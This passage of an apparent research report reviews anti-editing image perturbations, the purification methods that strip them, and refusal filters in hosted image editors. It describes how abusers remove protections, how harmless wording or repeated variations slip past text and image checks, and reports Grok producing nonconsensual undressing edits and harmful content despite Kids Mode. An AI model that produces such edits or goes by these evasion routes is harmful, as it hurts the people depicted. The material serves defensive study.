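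*DCT-Shield* (Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) changes the whole numbers stored in a JPEG file instead of the pixels. For example, if it changes a 4 to a 5 and the step is 10, the software restores 50, and saving the file again with the same step gives 5 again. The method decodes the altered numbers into a picture x′ and searches for changes that bring the encoder's output E(x′) as close to zero as possible. By default, each number can change by at most 1.

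Heavier compression than the owner planned for can still erase the change. With a step of 40, for example, both 37 and 50 would round to 1. Owners can prepare for this by choosing a larger step, but that makes the changes easier to see.

Bala and colleagues tested DCT-Shield on InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 1.5 Inpainting. When they saved the protected photos at JPEG qualities from 95 down to 65, DCT-Shield disrupted InstructPix2Pix edits more than four older methods did at every level. DiffusionGuard, which changes pixels directly, did much worse in its own developers' JPEG test. Its score with the familiar mask rose from 19.0 to 21.6 at quality 90 and about 23.5 at quality 70, close to the 24.4 for unprotected photos.

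Gu and colleagues' comparison is far less favorable to DCT-Shield, even without compression. Bala and colleagues found that it disrupted InstructPix2Pix slightly more than PhotoGuard did, with a PSNR of 12.2 dB against the clean edits. Gu and colleagues measured 18.1 dB, the weakest result of the ten methods they compared. The settings may explain much of the difference, since DCT-Shield normally takes 1,000 search steps and SPIN takes 20. Still, a 6 dB gap between two teams' tests of the same method on the same editor is a good reason to treat any ranking of these methods with caution.

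BlurGuard is also designed to survive such processing. Lee and colleagues group it with DCT-Shield because both shift the perturbation toward low frequencies, or patterns that change gradually over many pixels. These patterns are more likely to survive JPEG compression, which mainly discards fine ones.

Resizing can weaken the perturbation. Phone photos typically have 10 to 30 megapixels, but editors work at between 0.25 and 4 megapixels, so a 12-megapixel photo shrinks by a factor s of 1.7 to 7.1 along each side, depending on the editor. Shrinking roughly averages neighboring pixels, so changes that alternate between brighter and darker cancel out. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* that a perturbation resembling random noise keeps only 1/s² of its energy, or one-sixteenth at s = 4.

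Their own method, SRIM, protects the photo at whichever size its protection is weakest:

maximize the minimum over s of ‖E(R_s(x + δ)) − E(R_s(x))‖ / ‖E(R_s(x))‖, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

R_s shrinks the photo by the factor s, and the fraction measures how far the latent moves relative to its original length. Checking every size at every step would take too long, so for a 12-megapixel photo, SRIM picks six sizes across the range and tests one per step, most often the size where protection has been weakest so far.

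Guo and colleagues tested SRIM on 160 photos of about 11 megapixels, half of them showing people, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives the average LPIPS between edits of the protected photos and edits of the clean ones, made with the smallest of their three FLUX.2 editors. Higher values mean more disruption.

| Protection | Shrunk 2× | Shrunk 4× | Shrunk 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, calculated at one size | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
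| PhotoGuard, averaged over sizes | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Mist, averaged over sizes | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| SRIM's measure, averaged over sizes | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| SRIM | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Averaging over sizes improves protection at every size, but protection remains weak when the image is shrunk 8×. A pattern of medium width disrupts the editor at most sizes, which raises the average a great deal, but after 8× shrinking the pattern is too fine to have much effect. SRIM fixes this, though its protection is slightly weaker at intermediate sizes.

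The table also shows that most of SRIM's advantage over Mist comes from what it measures, since averaging that measure over sizes already doubles Mist's worst result. Returning to the weakest size was unnecessary. On 40 of the photos, choosing among the six sizes almost evenly gave a worst result of 0.41, compared with 0.40 for SRIM's usual settings and 0.36 for ordinary averaging. The improvement came from often choosing sizes at both ends of the range during the search.

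No perturbation can be ideal for every size. Guo and colleagues use a simplified model of the editor to compare the squared shift of the latent at the size where a perturbation is weakest with the squared shift that the best perturbation for a single known size could produce. They derive that the ratio of the first to the second can't exceed C / ln S, where S is the largest shrinking factor divided by the smallest and C depends on the editor. Because logarithms grow slowly, covering a much wider range of sizes lowers this limit relatively little.

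Compression is still a problem for SRIM. When Guo and colleagues shrank the photos and then saved them at JPEG quality 75, its worst result fell from 0.40 to 0.15, and the older methods fell to about 0.10 or less. The tests also used only two mild edits, turning the photo into a watercolor and adding snow, so the results don't show whether SRIM would stop an edit that undresses someone.

### An unknown model

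Most of the editors in these tests are old. InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 date from 2022. Anyone can still download them, but they now serve mainly as research benchmarks. An abuser would have little reason to pick InstructPix2Pix, because it often turned celebrities into different people when Choi and colleagues used it to edit their photos to show them in a jail.

| Method | Editors in its developers' tests | Current use of these editors |
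|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGuard | Stable Diffusion Inpainting 1 and 2, InstructPix2Pix | Mostly research |
| EditShield | InstructPix2Pix and a variant | Mostly research |
| DCT-Shield | InstructPix2Pix, Stable Diffusion 1.5 Inpainting | Mostly research |
| Universal perturbation | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, InstructPix2Pix | Mostly research |
| SPIN | InstructPix2Pix, Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | Research; newer models have overtaken Stable Diffusion 3 |
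| SRIM | Three FLUX.2 editors, InstructPix2Pix | FLUX.2 is in common use |

*Transfer* is the degree to which a perturbation made against one model also works against another. It is easiest when the models share an encoder, as the FLUX.2 editors do. Guo and colleagues attacked that encoder once per photo and tested the same protected photos on all three editors. The worst results were 0.46 and 0.45 on the two smaller editors and 0.39 on the largest, so the effect weakened as the denoising network grew. A photo's owner can't predict from these results what would happen with Qwen-Image-Edit, which has a different encoder.

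In a harder test, Choi and colleagues protected photos against Stable Diffusion Inpainting, then edited them with version 2, whose base model was trained from scratch. With new masks, DiffusionGuard scored 23.2 and PhotoGuard 23.7, where lower is better. This gap was a third of the gap on the original editor. The comparison didn't include unprotected photos, so it is hard to tell how much protection either method still gave.

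Lee and colleagues developed a *universal* perturbation, a single pattern that people can add to any photo. They trained it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 10,000 captioned images and a budget of 10/255. It exploits cross-attention, the part of the denoising network that links areas of the picture to words in the prompt. The training minimizes the sum of two terms:

L_inject = Σ ‖A(x + δ, target word) − A(target image, target word)‖²

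L_suppress = −Σ ‖A(x + δ, caption) − A(x, caption)‖²

A is the output of a cross-attention layer, and the sums run over the layers. The injection term makes the network process any photo as a picture of the target, for example a tiger. The suppression term weakens the link between the photo and its real caption. An editing model given a protected photo of a dog then processes it as if it showed a tiger, and much of the dog is lost.

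The pattern did about as well as PhotoGuard's encoder attack, even though it doesn't depend on what is in the photo, while the encoder attack had a larger budget of 16/255 and a separate calculation for each photo. On real photos, the PSNR against clean edits was 14.8 dB for the pattern and 14.6 dB for the encoder attack with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 12.9 and 12.7 dB with version 2.0, and 13.8 and 14.3 dB with InstructPix2Pix.

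However, the three editors are closely related to the training model. Version 1.4 is its immediate predecessor, InstructPix2Pix is built on version 1.5, and all of them use U-Nets. A pattern trained on a U-Net's cross-attention will probably do worse on transformer editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit.

Transformer editors seem harder to disrupt, even when the defender has a copy of the model. Gu and colleagues calculated each protection using the same editor they tested it on. With new instructions, the nine older methods made 79% to 85% of edits fail on InstructPix2Pix, but only 50% to 69% on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer. EditShield made the fewest edits fail on both.

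### Computing time and visible noise

Gu and colleagues timed SPIN at 16 seconds per image on a fast consumer graphics card, about twice as long as PhotoGuard's encoder attack. On a data-center processor, 11 seconds of DiffusionGuard's search disrupted edits with new masks about as much as 90 seconds of PhotoGuard's, as measured by PSNR.

Full-size photos take longer. SRIM took about three minutes for an average photo of 17 megapixels, although it encodes only shrunken copies. Searching on the original pixels took 57 minutes for a 12.6-megapixel photo, and most of the test photos were too large to process this way in the graphics processor's 48 GB of memory.

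DiffVax avoids the search by training a network to produce a suitable perturbation for a new photo in a single pass. FastProtect, a similar method, combines perturbations prepared in advance. Lee and colleagues timed FastProtect at 0.04 seconds on a graphics processor and 2.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. It disrupted edits less than PhotoGuard's slower encoder attack, with an LPIPS of 0.45 from the clean edits compared with 0.58. Lee and colleagues also point out that networks of this kind need a graphics processor to run in real time.

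Applying a universal perturbation takes almost no time on any device, because the software only adds stored numbers to the pixels. But reusing one pattern on many photos is risky, because someone might work it out. Lee and colleagues respond that retraining produces a different pattern, even with the same target word.

Owners also have to accept visible changes to the photo. With a budget of 16/255, a medium-gray pixel of value 128 can end up anywhere from 112 to 144. Two neighboring pixels that used to match can then differ by up to 32 levels, about an eighth of the brightness range. Up close, a cheek or forehead can look grainy or blotchy.

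Measurements over a whole photo can hide how visible the noise is. In Choi and colleagues' test at 16/255, AdvDM's protected photos had a PSNR of 32 dB against the originals, and DiffusionGuard's had nearly 42 dB. DiffusionGuard changes only the face, so the untouched background raises its score. When they zoomed in, the noise was about equally visible with every method.

PSNR also doesn't always match people's judgment. Bala and colleagues asked people to rate how clean protected photos looked, and DCT-Shield scored 4.2, ahead of PhotoGuard at 4.0 and AdvDM at 2.4. Yet DCT-Shield's photos had a slightly lower PSNR than PhotoGuard's, meaning they had changed more overall. The location and coarseness of the changes can matter more to a viewer than their average size.

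Newer methods can use smaller budgets, which make the perturbation less visible. In Guo and colleagues' test, SRIM at 2/255 disrupted edits more than older methods did at 8/255. But patterns coarse enough to survive when a photo is shrunk for editing also survive when it is shrunk to fit a viewer's screen. At 4/255, after reduction to one megapixel, SRIM's photos had an LPIPS of 0.21 from the originals, compared with 0.07 for PhotoGuard averaged over sizes. When Guo and colleagues lowered SRIM's budget until that LPIPS was 0.10, its worst result for disrupting edits was still 0.34, about twice that of the best older method at the same LPIPS.

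## How well perturbations hold up against purification and adaptive attackers

SRIM and the methods before it are designed to help a photo's protection survive unintended damage, such as when a website compresses the photo or an editor shrinks it. An abuser may also remove the protection on purpose, usually through purification, which means cleaning the photo before editing it. An *adaptive attacker* knows how the defense works and chooses a method to defeat it.

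The abuser has the advantage of acting second. The owner picks one perturbation, posts the photo and can't change the copies that other people save. The abuser can then try several ways of removing the perturbation and keep the best result, switch to another editing model, or wait a year for a better one. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, consider the owner's disadvantage inherent in such protections. They studied tools for painters, but the argument applies equally to photos of people.

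*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the strongest recent protections. It spreads an editing model's attention so evenly over a photo that the model can't pick out the details it needs. On FLUX.2, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255, it cut the share of successful edits from 81% to 3.3% in 300 test cases. Retrying an edit takes an abuser almost no effort, but the protection still worked when Grebe and colleagues repeated instructions with new random seeds, so its failures probably depend more on the photo and the request than on luck. If attempts were independent, each with a 3.3% chance of success, 20 tries would give about even odds of at least one good edit, and 50 would give an 82% chance. An abuser who also cleans the photo between attempts is a harder test.

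### Why purification works

A perturbation has to be a faint pattern suited to a particular model. Because it is faint, compression rounds part of it away along with other fine detail.

Regeneration means having another generative model rebuild the photo. Because that model has learned what ordinary photos look like, it tends to redraw a cheek as skin and leave out the faint pattern on top. The new picture doesn't have to match the original exactly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers rarely restore the original and mostly smooth the perturbation until it no longer has its intended effect. Regeneration could fail if the perturbation also disrupts the rebuilding model, so it should work best with a model very different from the defender's surrogate.

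Learned removal is possible because protection tools are usually public, so anyone can run one on their own pictures and train a network on the versions before and after. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) examined Glaze and Nightshade, a related tool that corrupts what a model learns about a concept. They found that the perturbations are regular patterns that closely follow the content of the picture, which makes them easier for a network to recognize. More random patterns might be harder to detect, but purely random noise barely disturbs an editing model.

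People who run an open-weight model can also change the model instead of the photo. Peng, Wang and colleagues (*CAT*, 2025) compared nine protections with random noise of the same strength and found that every protection shifted the photo's latent further from its original position than the noise did. They then trained small additions to the encoder and decoder until the model could reproduce protected pictures correctly, which greatly weakened the protections. They tested training a model on someone's pictures rather than editing them, but PhotoGuard's encoder attack depends on the same kind of distortion.

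### The first removal methods

Most early research on removing protections was also about training, especially on artists' work. IMPRESS, from 2023, was the first purification method designed for these protections. Protected pictures usually come out distorted when a model encodes and decodes them, so IMPRESS searches for a similar picture that comes out intact. Glaze's developers objected that the IMPRESS evaluation relied on automatic scores and that the method worked poorly on contemporary artists' work. GridPure, from 2024, uses a diffusion model to clean a picture in overlapping patches, which lets it handle high resolutions.

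Hönig and colleagues answered the objections to IMPRESS with a study of human judgments. They protected works by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, applied four removal methods and trained models on the resulting images. Participants compared these models' imitations with those of a model trained on unprotected works. If removal were perfect, participants would prefer each kind half the time. With the best removal method, they preferred the imitation based on protected works more than 40% of the time for the median artist, for each of the three protection tools. The rate was similar for historical (42%) and contemporary (44%) artists.

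An imitator can also use all four methods and keep the best picture for each prompt. Participants preferred these pictures to the imitations based on unprotected works, although the comparison favored the imitator because there was only one imitation per prompt based on unprotected works.

Glaze often failed even when nobody tried to remove it. Participants preferred the imitation based on Glaze-protected works 30% of the time, while the original evaluation of Glaze implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in how they trained the model. After they shared their results, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which counters these methods but can't help pictures already protected with earlier versions.

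LightShed (2025) removes perturbations with a trained neural network. The network reconstructs the perturbation from a picture, and LightShed uses this reconstruction to detect whether the picture is protected. If it is, LightShed subtracts the reconstruction from the picture.

### Editing photos after purification

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested purification on pictures protected against editing. They used Choi and colleagues' 42 pictures, each with five masks and ten prompts, for a total of 2,100 edits. They protected the pictures with six methods at a budget of 16/255. Two of these have not yet appeared in this report. They are AdvPaint, which targets inpainting, and SDS, which approximates the gradient with less computation than AdvDM. All six methods used Stable Diffusion 1.5 Inpainting as the surrogate.

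Their main purifier is a large transformer that they trained to rebuild ordinary photos from noisy copies. The training data included no protected photos. The table gives the PSNR, in decibels, between edits of the purified photos and edits of the unprotected originals on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Higher values mean the abuser came closer to the edit of the original.

| Photo | No processing | JPEG | GridPure | Zhao and colleagues' purifier |
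|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 18.4 | 16.6 | 19.3 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 16.3 | 16.1 | 17.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 17.5 |
| SDS | 16.0 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 19.1 |
| Unprotected | – | 22.2 | 16.6 | 19.6 |

The last row, which shows the results for an unprotected photo, is the baseline for the others. Processing changes any photo, so even an unprotected one gives a somewhat different edit afterward. The last row therefore shows the best an abuser could hope for from each kind of processing.

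By this standard, JPEG compression removes only part of the protection. DiffusionGuard's score rises from 15.2 to 18.4 dB, but an unprotected photo reaches 22.2 dB after the same compression. The squared difference from the clean edit is therefore still about 2.4 times as large with DiffusionGuard as for an unprotected photo, and about 3.8 times as large with PhotoGuard.

Zhao and colleagues' purifier does much better. It brings DiffusionGuard to 19.3 dB out of a possible 19.6, so hardly any of the protection remains. It brings PhotoGuard to only 17.5 dB, or 18.3 dB with settings suited to PhotoGuard's stronger distortion. GridPure also seems to remove most of the protection, since all six methods end up within about half a decibel of the unprotected photos, but its scores are low because it damages the photos itself. IMPRESS didn't help the abuser with five of the six methods, leaving the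 edits further from the clean edits than they were without processing.

PSNR probably understates the abuser's success, because an abuser doesn't need the exact picture that the clean photo would have produced. Zhao and colleagues also used ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences that scores how well a picture fits its prompt and how good it looks. Edits of unprotected photos scored about 0.10. Edits of photos protected by DiffusionGuard scored −0.46 without processing and 0.03 after JPEG compression, so compression undid most of the protection by this measure. For PhotoGuard, compression raised the score from −0.25 to −0.04, a little over half of the way to the unprotected score. Edits of photos protected by AdvDM scored 0.03 before any processing, so AdvDM had little effect on their quality.

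Perturbations with a smaller budget are easier to remove. At 8/255, all six methods scored between 19.4 and 19.7 dB after Zhao and colleagues' purifier, practically the same as unprotected photos. This is a problem for newer methods that use small budgets to make the perturbation hard to see.

The purifier took about a minute per photo on a consumer graphics card. An abuser has to purify each photo only once, because they can then edit the cleaned copy any number of times.

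### Do perturbations transfer poorly?

Zhao and colleagues attribute these results largely to poor transfer between different kinds of models, but their measurements only partly support this. They calculated the perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the perturbations still clearly disrupted edits made with version 2.0. DiffusionGuard's PSNR was 15.2 dB on version 1.5 and 15.3 dB on version 2.0, while PhotoGuard's fell from 14.7 dB to 14.2 dB. ImageReward scores show some weakening. Edits of photos protected by DiffusionGuard scored about 0.56 below edits of unprotected photos on version 1.5 and about 0.38 below on version 2.0.

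The claim about more distant editors rests largely on example pictures. Zhao and colleagues report that ChatGPT, Gemini, Seedream, Qwen-Image and Step1X-Edit all edited protected photos about as well as clean ones. In one example, the edit places a kitten indoors on a table. They published no scores for this comparison, so it doesn't show how often protection fails on these editors or whether some of the six methods transfer better than others.

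The purifier provides better, though indirect, evidence. It is a transformer, and it rebuilt the photos, so the perturbations, which were meant for a U-Net, can't have disrupted it badly. But Zhao and colleagues had trained it to ignore noise, so an ordinary transformer editor might be more vulnerable.

Three of the protections were also computed directly on Step1X-Edit, a transformer editor. Purification raised the PSNR of edits of the protected photos from 17.7–20.1 dB to 22.6–23.0 dB. Using a modern surrogate therefore didn't preserve the protection when the purifier was a different model.

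Other researchers report better transfer. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, lists five methods that their developers found to work on editors with a different architecture, including AdvPaint, BlurGuard and Lee and colleagues' universal perturbation. The universal perturbation is a weak example, because it was tested on editors closely related to the model used to train it.

A perturbation calculated on one model can transfer very well to others in the same family. Grebe and colleagues calculated theirs on a compressed copy of FLUX.2 and tested the same photos on four variants, including a smaller model and one retrained for a painting style. Between 1% and 6% of the edits succeeded, compared with 67% to 77% for unprotected photos. This matters because many people use such variants. To cover FIBO-Edit, an editor from another family, they included it in the calculation. With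 a perturbation budget of 12/255, 1.7% of edits then succeeded on FLUX.2 and 7.7% on FIBO-Edit. An owner can therefore prepare for several known editors at once by accepting a more visible perturbation, but can't prepare for an editor that doesn't exist yet.

### Purification with general image models

Zhao and colleagues had to train their purifier, but Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) show in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that attackers can often remove protections without training a model. They used general image models without modifying them or knowing anything about the protection. Their eight case studies cover six schemes, half of them watermarks.

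The scheme closest to photo editing is UnGANable, which protects faces from GANs, an older type of generator. A GAN-based editor first has to find an internal code that reproduces the face, and UnGANable disrupts this search. Pleimling and colleagues started with 500 face images and kept only those that UnGANable protected successfully, so none of the reconstructed faces initially matched the right person. After the best open-weight model cleaned the images, 77.8% matched.

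However, simple blurring achieved 63%. This suggests that UnGANable is fragile, so the result is a poor guide to how PhotoGuard or VETO would do. Pleimling and colleagues did not test either of them or any other method designed to stop diffusion models from editing a photo.

The paper concludes that larger and more advanced models remove protection better. Newer models did do better in the face test, but size alone doesn't explain the results. A model with 2 billion parameters reached 77.8%, slightly ahead of one with 12 billion at 76.1%. An older model with 6.6 billion parameters reached 63.7%, hardly more than blurring. Abusers still gain an advantage over time, because image models improve every year and a photo's perturbation stays the same.

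General models also cleaned protected pictures better than methods designed for the purpose. Pleimling and colleagues trained a model on cleaned copies of 19 Van Gogh pictures that had been protected by Mist, then had a classifier name the style of the pictures the model generated. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three guesses for 75% of them after cleaning with a general model, compared with 48% for a specialized method and 1% without cleaning. However, he was its first guess for only 4%, so the imitation was far from perfect by this measure.

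Pleimling and colleagues also had 15 people compare pairs of cat pictures, one generated by a model trained on clean photos and the other by a model trained on purified photos. When LightShed purified the photos, participants preferred the picture from the clean-photo model in over 85% of the pairs, so LightShed had not fully removed Mist. When a commercial image model purified them, participants preferred the picture from the purified-photo model in more than 80% of the pairs.

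### Protections designed to survive purification

A defender who expects purification can include it in the search for the perturbation. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable, purifying the image after every search step so that the next step would have to make up for what purification removed. They used 17 images on which removal had worked before. It still worked on 83% of them, so only about three kept their protection. The search stopped making progress after four steps. A similar attempt with SIREN, which marks pictures so that their owner can tell if someone trained a model on them, failed completely.

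*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* offers a likely reason. Searching for a perturbation that survives purification requires calculating how changing each pixel would affect the purified photo. Doing this exactly for a diffusion model takes a lot of computation, so researchers often purify the photo but calculate the gradient as if purification had changed nothing. This shortcut works reasonably well for blurring and JPEG, which leave a photo nearly the same. A diffusion purifier noticeably changes even clean photos, so the shortcut points the search in the wrong direction.

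Two failed attempts on two schemes don't prove that the goal is impossible. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) presents AntiPure, which adds guidance aimed at the purifier and still has an effect after diffusion-based cleaning. It is meant to prevent training on photos, and it requires access to the purifier's parameters. An abuser can remove that advantage by switching to another purifier, and AntiPure's developers leave making it work better across purifiers to future work.

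Ordinary processing is easier to prepare for, but it still weakens protection. VETO's basic version loses much of its effect after cropping or JPEG compression, so Grebe and colleagues made another version by averaging over random crops, sizes, rotations and compression levels, and raised the budget to 8/255. With this version, edits to unprocessed photos succeeded at 3% of the rate for unprotected photos. That figure rose to an average of 31% after a crop, a resize, a rotation or compression, and to 55% after compression followed by resizing, which imitates what social media sites do to uploads. Someone who saves a photo from a social network might therefore get past much of the protection without trying to. GridPure weakened the protection even more.

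### Protected photos that follow the prompt better

Even without purification, a perturbation can have an effect that the photo's owner didn't want. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) protected thousands of everyday photos with PhotoGuard and edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some prompts were close to the photo's caption, such as changing a girl in a pink dress at a cabin into a boy in a blue shirt at a brick house, while others were unrelated to the photo, such as two cats on a couch.

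The edit of the protected photo matched the prompt at least as well as the edit of the unprotected photo in 54% to 68% of cases, depending on the prompt and the measure. For prompts that asked for a change of artistic style, the share was 68% to 78%. For paintings protected by Mist or Glaze, it was 54% to 57%, slightly more than the 50% expected if protection made no difference.

Tang and colleagues suggest that this happens because a diffusion model replaces noisy areas with new content based on the prompt. A perturbation adds noise, so the model keeps less of the photo and follows the prompt more closely.

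If this explanation is right, the finding is less alarming for portraits than it sounds. Someone who only wants an image that matches a prompt can generate one without anybody's photo. If editing a protected portrait produces a good picture of a stranger, the protection has worked, even if the picture matches the prompt perfectly. Prompt scores don't measure whether the person is still recognizable, so they can't be used to tell this outcome from a harmful edit. The finding is more worrying for inpainting, where the mask can preserve the face while the prompt controls everything else. However, Choi and colleagues tested inpainting and found that PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard made edits match the prompt less well.

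### PREEMPT and the effect of routine processing

Tang and Bharati (2026) conclude in *PREEMPT* that everyday processing is generally not enough to defeat protective perturbations, a more favorable finding than that of Zhao and colleagues. They tested PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM and SDST on faces, artworks and objects, with a perturbation budget of 12/255. They compressed, blurred, cropped or flipped the photos, or changed their brightness and contrast.

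Their measurement doesn't support this conclusion, because in this test they only compared each processed photo with the original and didn't try to edit it. They used neural networks that measure similarity in identity, style or content, where a score of 1 means the same as the original. PhotoGuard's photos scored 0.900 before processing, 0.895 after moderate JPEG compression and 0.856 after cropping. Unprotected photos scored 0.988 after the same compression and 0.940 after cropping. The protected photos therefore still differed slightly from the originals by this measure, but an editing model might work on them anyway. Zhao and colleagues ran the relevant test by compressing the photos and then editing them.

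PREEMPT's main contribution is to follow a photo through several successive edits. Its *protection survival ratio* is S(d)/S(0), where S(d) is the similarity to the original after d edits and S(0) is the similarity of the protected photo before any edits. Tang and Bharati interpret a falling ratio as a loss of robustness. This makes sense for the watermarks they also tested, because there S measures how much of the hidden message a detector can still read. But for a perturbation, low similarity after an edit may mean that the protection worked and the editor failed to preserve the person or scene.

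Their results for a single edit with InstructPix2Pix show the problem. The last column below is the ratio calculated from their averages.

| Photo | Similarity before the edit | Similarity after the edit | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mist | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| SDST | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| AdvDM | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

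Unprotected photos have the highest similarity scores, so a high score does not by itself show that protection survived. The useful comparison is between the rows. An edit lowers the score of an unprotected photo to 0.73 because it changes the picture, and PhotoGuard lowers it by a further 0.28.

Tang and Bharati make the same comparison for longer sequences. They put unprotected photos through the same edits and calculate:

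Δ(d) = S_clean(d) − S_prot(d)

A positive Δ means that protection changed the result beyond what the edits alone did. The similarity of unprotected photos fell to about 0.49 after four edits of the same type, and to about 0.64 in mixed sequences, which also included routine processing. All four protections still had a positive Δ, which is evidence that a perturbation can keep affecting the results through several rounds of editing and some routine processing.

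Tang and Bharati's finding is also compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results. After JPEG compression, edits of photos protected by PhotoGuard were still almost 6 dB further from the clean edits than edits of unprotected photos were. Both studies found that protection survives some routine processing, and Zhao and colleagues also measured how much of it was lost. Neither result is strong evidence about current editors, since Tang and Bharati used InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Tang and Bharati treat deliberate purification as a separate question.

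PREEMPT also shows that the first edit matters most. In sequences of one type of edit, it caused 63% to 93% of the total fall in the ratio, depending on the method. In mixed sequences, where the first step was sometimes only a crop or a blur, it caused 44% to 52%. The ratio barely moved until the first edit that changed the content. But the ranking of methods over long sequences is hard to use, because a perturbation scores better when the edited pictures stay closer to the original.

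### Is a higher cost worth having?

Grebe and colleagues say their method makes misuse harder but that purification can weaken it. Like Salman and colleagues before them, they don't promise to stop a determined abuser. Many crimes are opportunistic, though, so a small obstacle may make some people give up. Zhao and colleagues, who defeated six protections, still recommend perturbations as one layer of defense, alongside records of a photo's origin and enforcement by platforms.

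How much a perturbation hinders an abuser depends on who the abuser is. The people who asked Grok to undress Julie Yukari typed a sentence under her post. They would probably not have bothered to purify a photo first, so a perturbation that worked against Grok might have stopped many of them. But Grok is a hosted editor, and perturbations can usually be calculated precisely only for open-weight editors, whose users are more likely to know how to run a second model that removes them. Perturbations therefore work best against the editors whose users can most easily remove them. Apps that put an open-weight editor behind a simple button are an exception, because their users may have no technical skill.

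The added work for the abuser is also small compared with the owner's, because the owner has to protect every photo and accept some visible noise in each, while the abuser only has to clean the one they want. VETO took about 70 seconds to protect one image on a data-center graphics processor, and Zhao and colleagues' purifier took about a minute to remove a protection.

Hönig and colleagues argue that a weak protection can leave people worse off than none, because artists who trust a tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The tools in their study had more than a million downloads and favorable press coverage, but gave artists no way to check how vulnerable their own work was, and vulnerability varied a great deal between artists. Pleimling and colleagues also warn of a false sense of security, since the owner has only one chance to protect an image.

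Neither study measured whether people take more risks because they trust a protection. The danger is plausible, and it depends heavily on what people believe the tool can do. Someone who reads in the MIT article that PhotoGuard makes manipulation "nearly impossible" might post a photo she would otherwise have shared only with friends. If she had already decided to post it and knew the protection might fail, she would lose only a few minutes and a little image quality.

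## Refusals and consent checks inside editing services

When an editing service refuses a harmful edit, it protects even photos that have no protective perturbation. But services differ widely in what they refuse, and they usually can't know whether the person in the picture agreed to the edit.

### The checks a request goes through

A service can start with checks on the account, such as charging for editing, restricting what minors see, limiting the number of pictures and banning people who break its rules. Bans depend on a user's history, so they do little to prevent a first offense. Age settings help only if they change what the service produces. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok with its "Kids Mode" switched on and still got harmful content, including sexually violent language.

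OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the following checks in ChatGPT's current image editor. A language model reads the request and can refuse it before an image is generated. This catches open requests for nudity but can miss harmful requests phrased in harmless words. The wording alone often doesn't show whether a request is harmful, since "put her in a swimsuit" could refer to a drawing, the user or somebody's young daughter.

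A second model then examines the uploaded photo together with the text. For example, it could stop the swimsuit edit because the person looks like a child. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it, which can catch nudity that the user didn't openly ask for. But it can only assess what is visible, so it can't distinguish a convincing fake of an attorney in tears from a real news photo.

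After the edit, the company can review its records for signs that someone is trying to get past the filters, such as fifty variations on an odd request that might mean nothing on its own. It can also act against individual users. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026, xAI sued a man over sexualized images of adults and children that he had allegedly made with Grok.

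The person in the picture can also report it. According to xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), victims don't need an account to file a report, and the company promises to remove such images within 48 hours. By then others may have saved copies, and victims can't report pictures they don't know about.

### How much the filters catch

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports on the text check and the image check separately. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and an automated grader judged each result ten times. The "thinking" mode reasons about a request before generating the image.

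| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the test | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that the text check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Images that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the text check caught 60 of the 87 forbidden images that the image check missed, so having both clearly helps. In thinking mode, the model more often turned a forbidden request into a harmless picture, which left fewer forbidden images to catch. The two checks together missed one in eight of those, compared with one in 25 in standard mode, probably because the remaining images were harder to recognize. These effects cancel out, and in both modes the forbidden images that would have reached the user made up a little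 under 0.9% of all test images.

OpenAI reports failure rates of 1.1% and 1.4% for the two models in the newer Images 2.5, compared with 1.6% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. On sexual prompts, the better model failed 0.5% of the time, which is consistent with a single failure in 193 prompts.

Both tests cover a range of content, including gore and extremism, and OpenAI doesn't report separate results for edits of real people's photos. It also doesn't report how often the filters refuse harmless requests, which matters because a service that refused every request would score perfectly on both tests.

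### Why a filter can't see consent

Suppose a woman uploads a vacation photo of herself and asks the editor to replace her dress with a bikini, and her former boyfriend later uploads the same file with the same words. Any check that uses only the photo and the request, however good its image recognition, will give both of them the same result, so it will either refuse her or help him.

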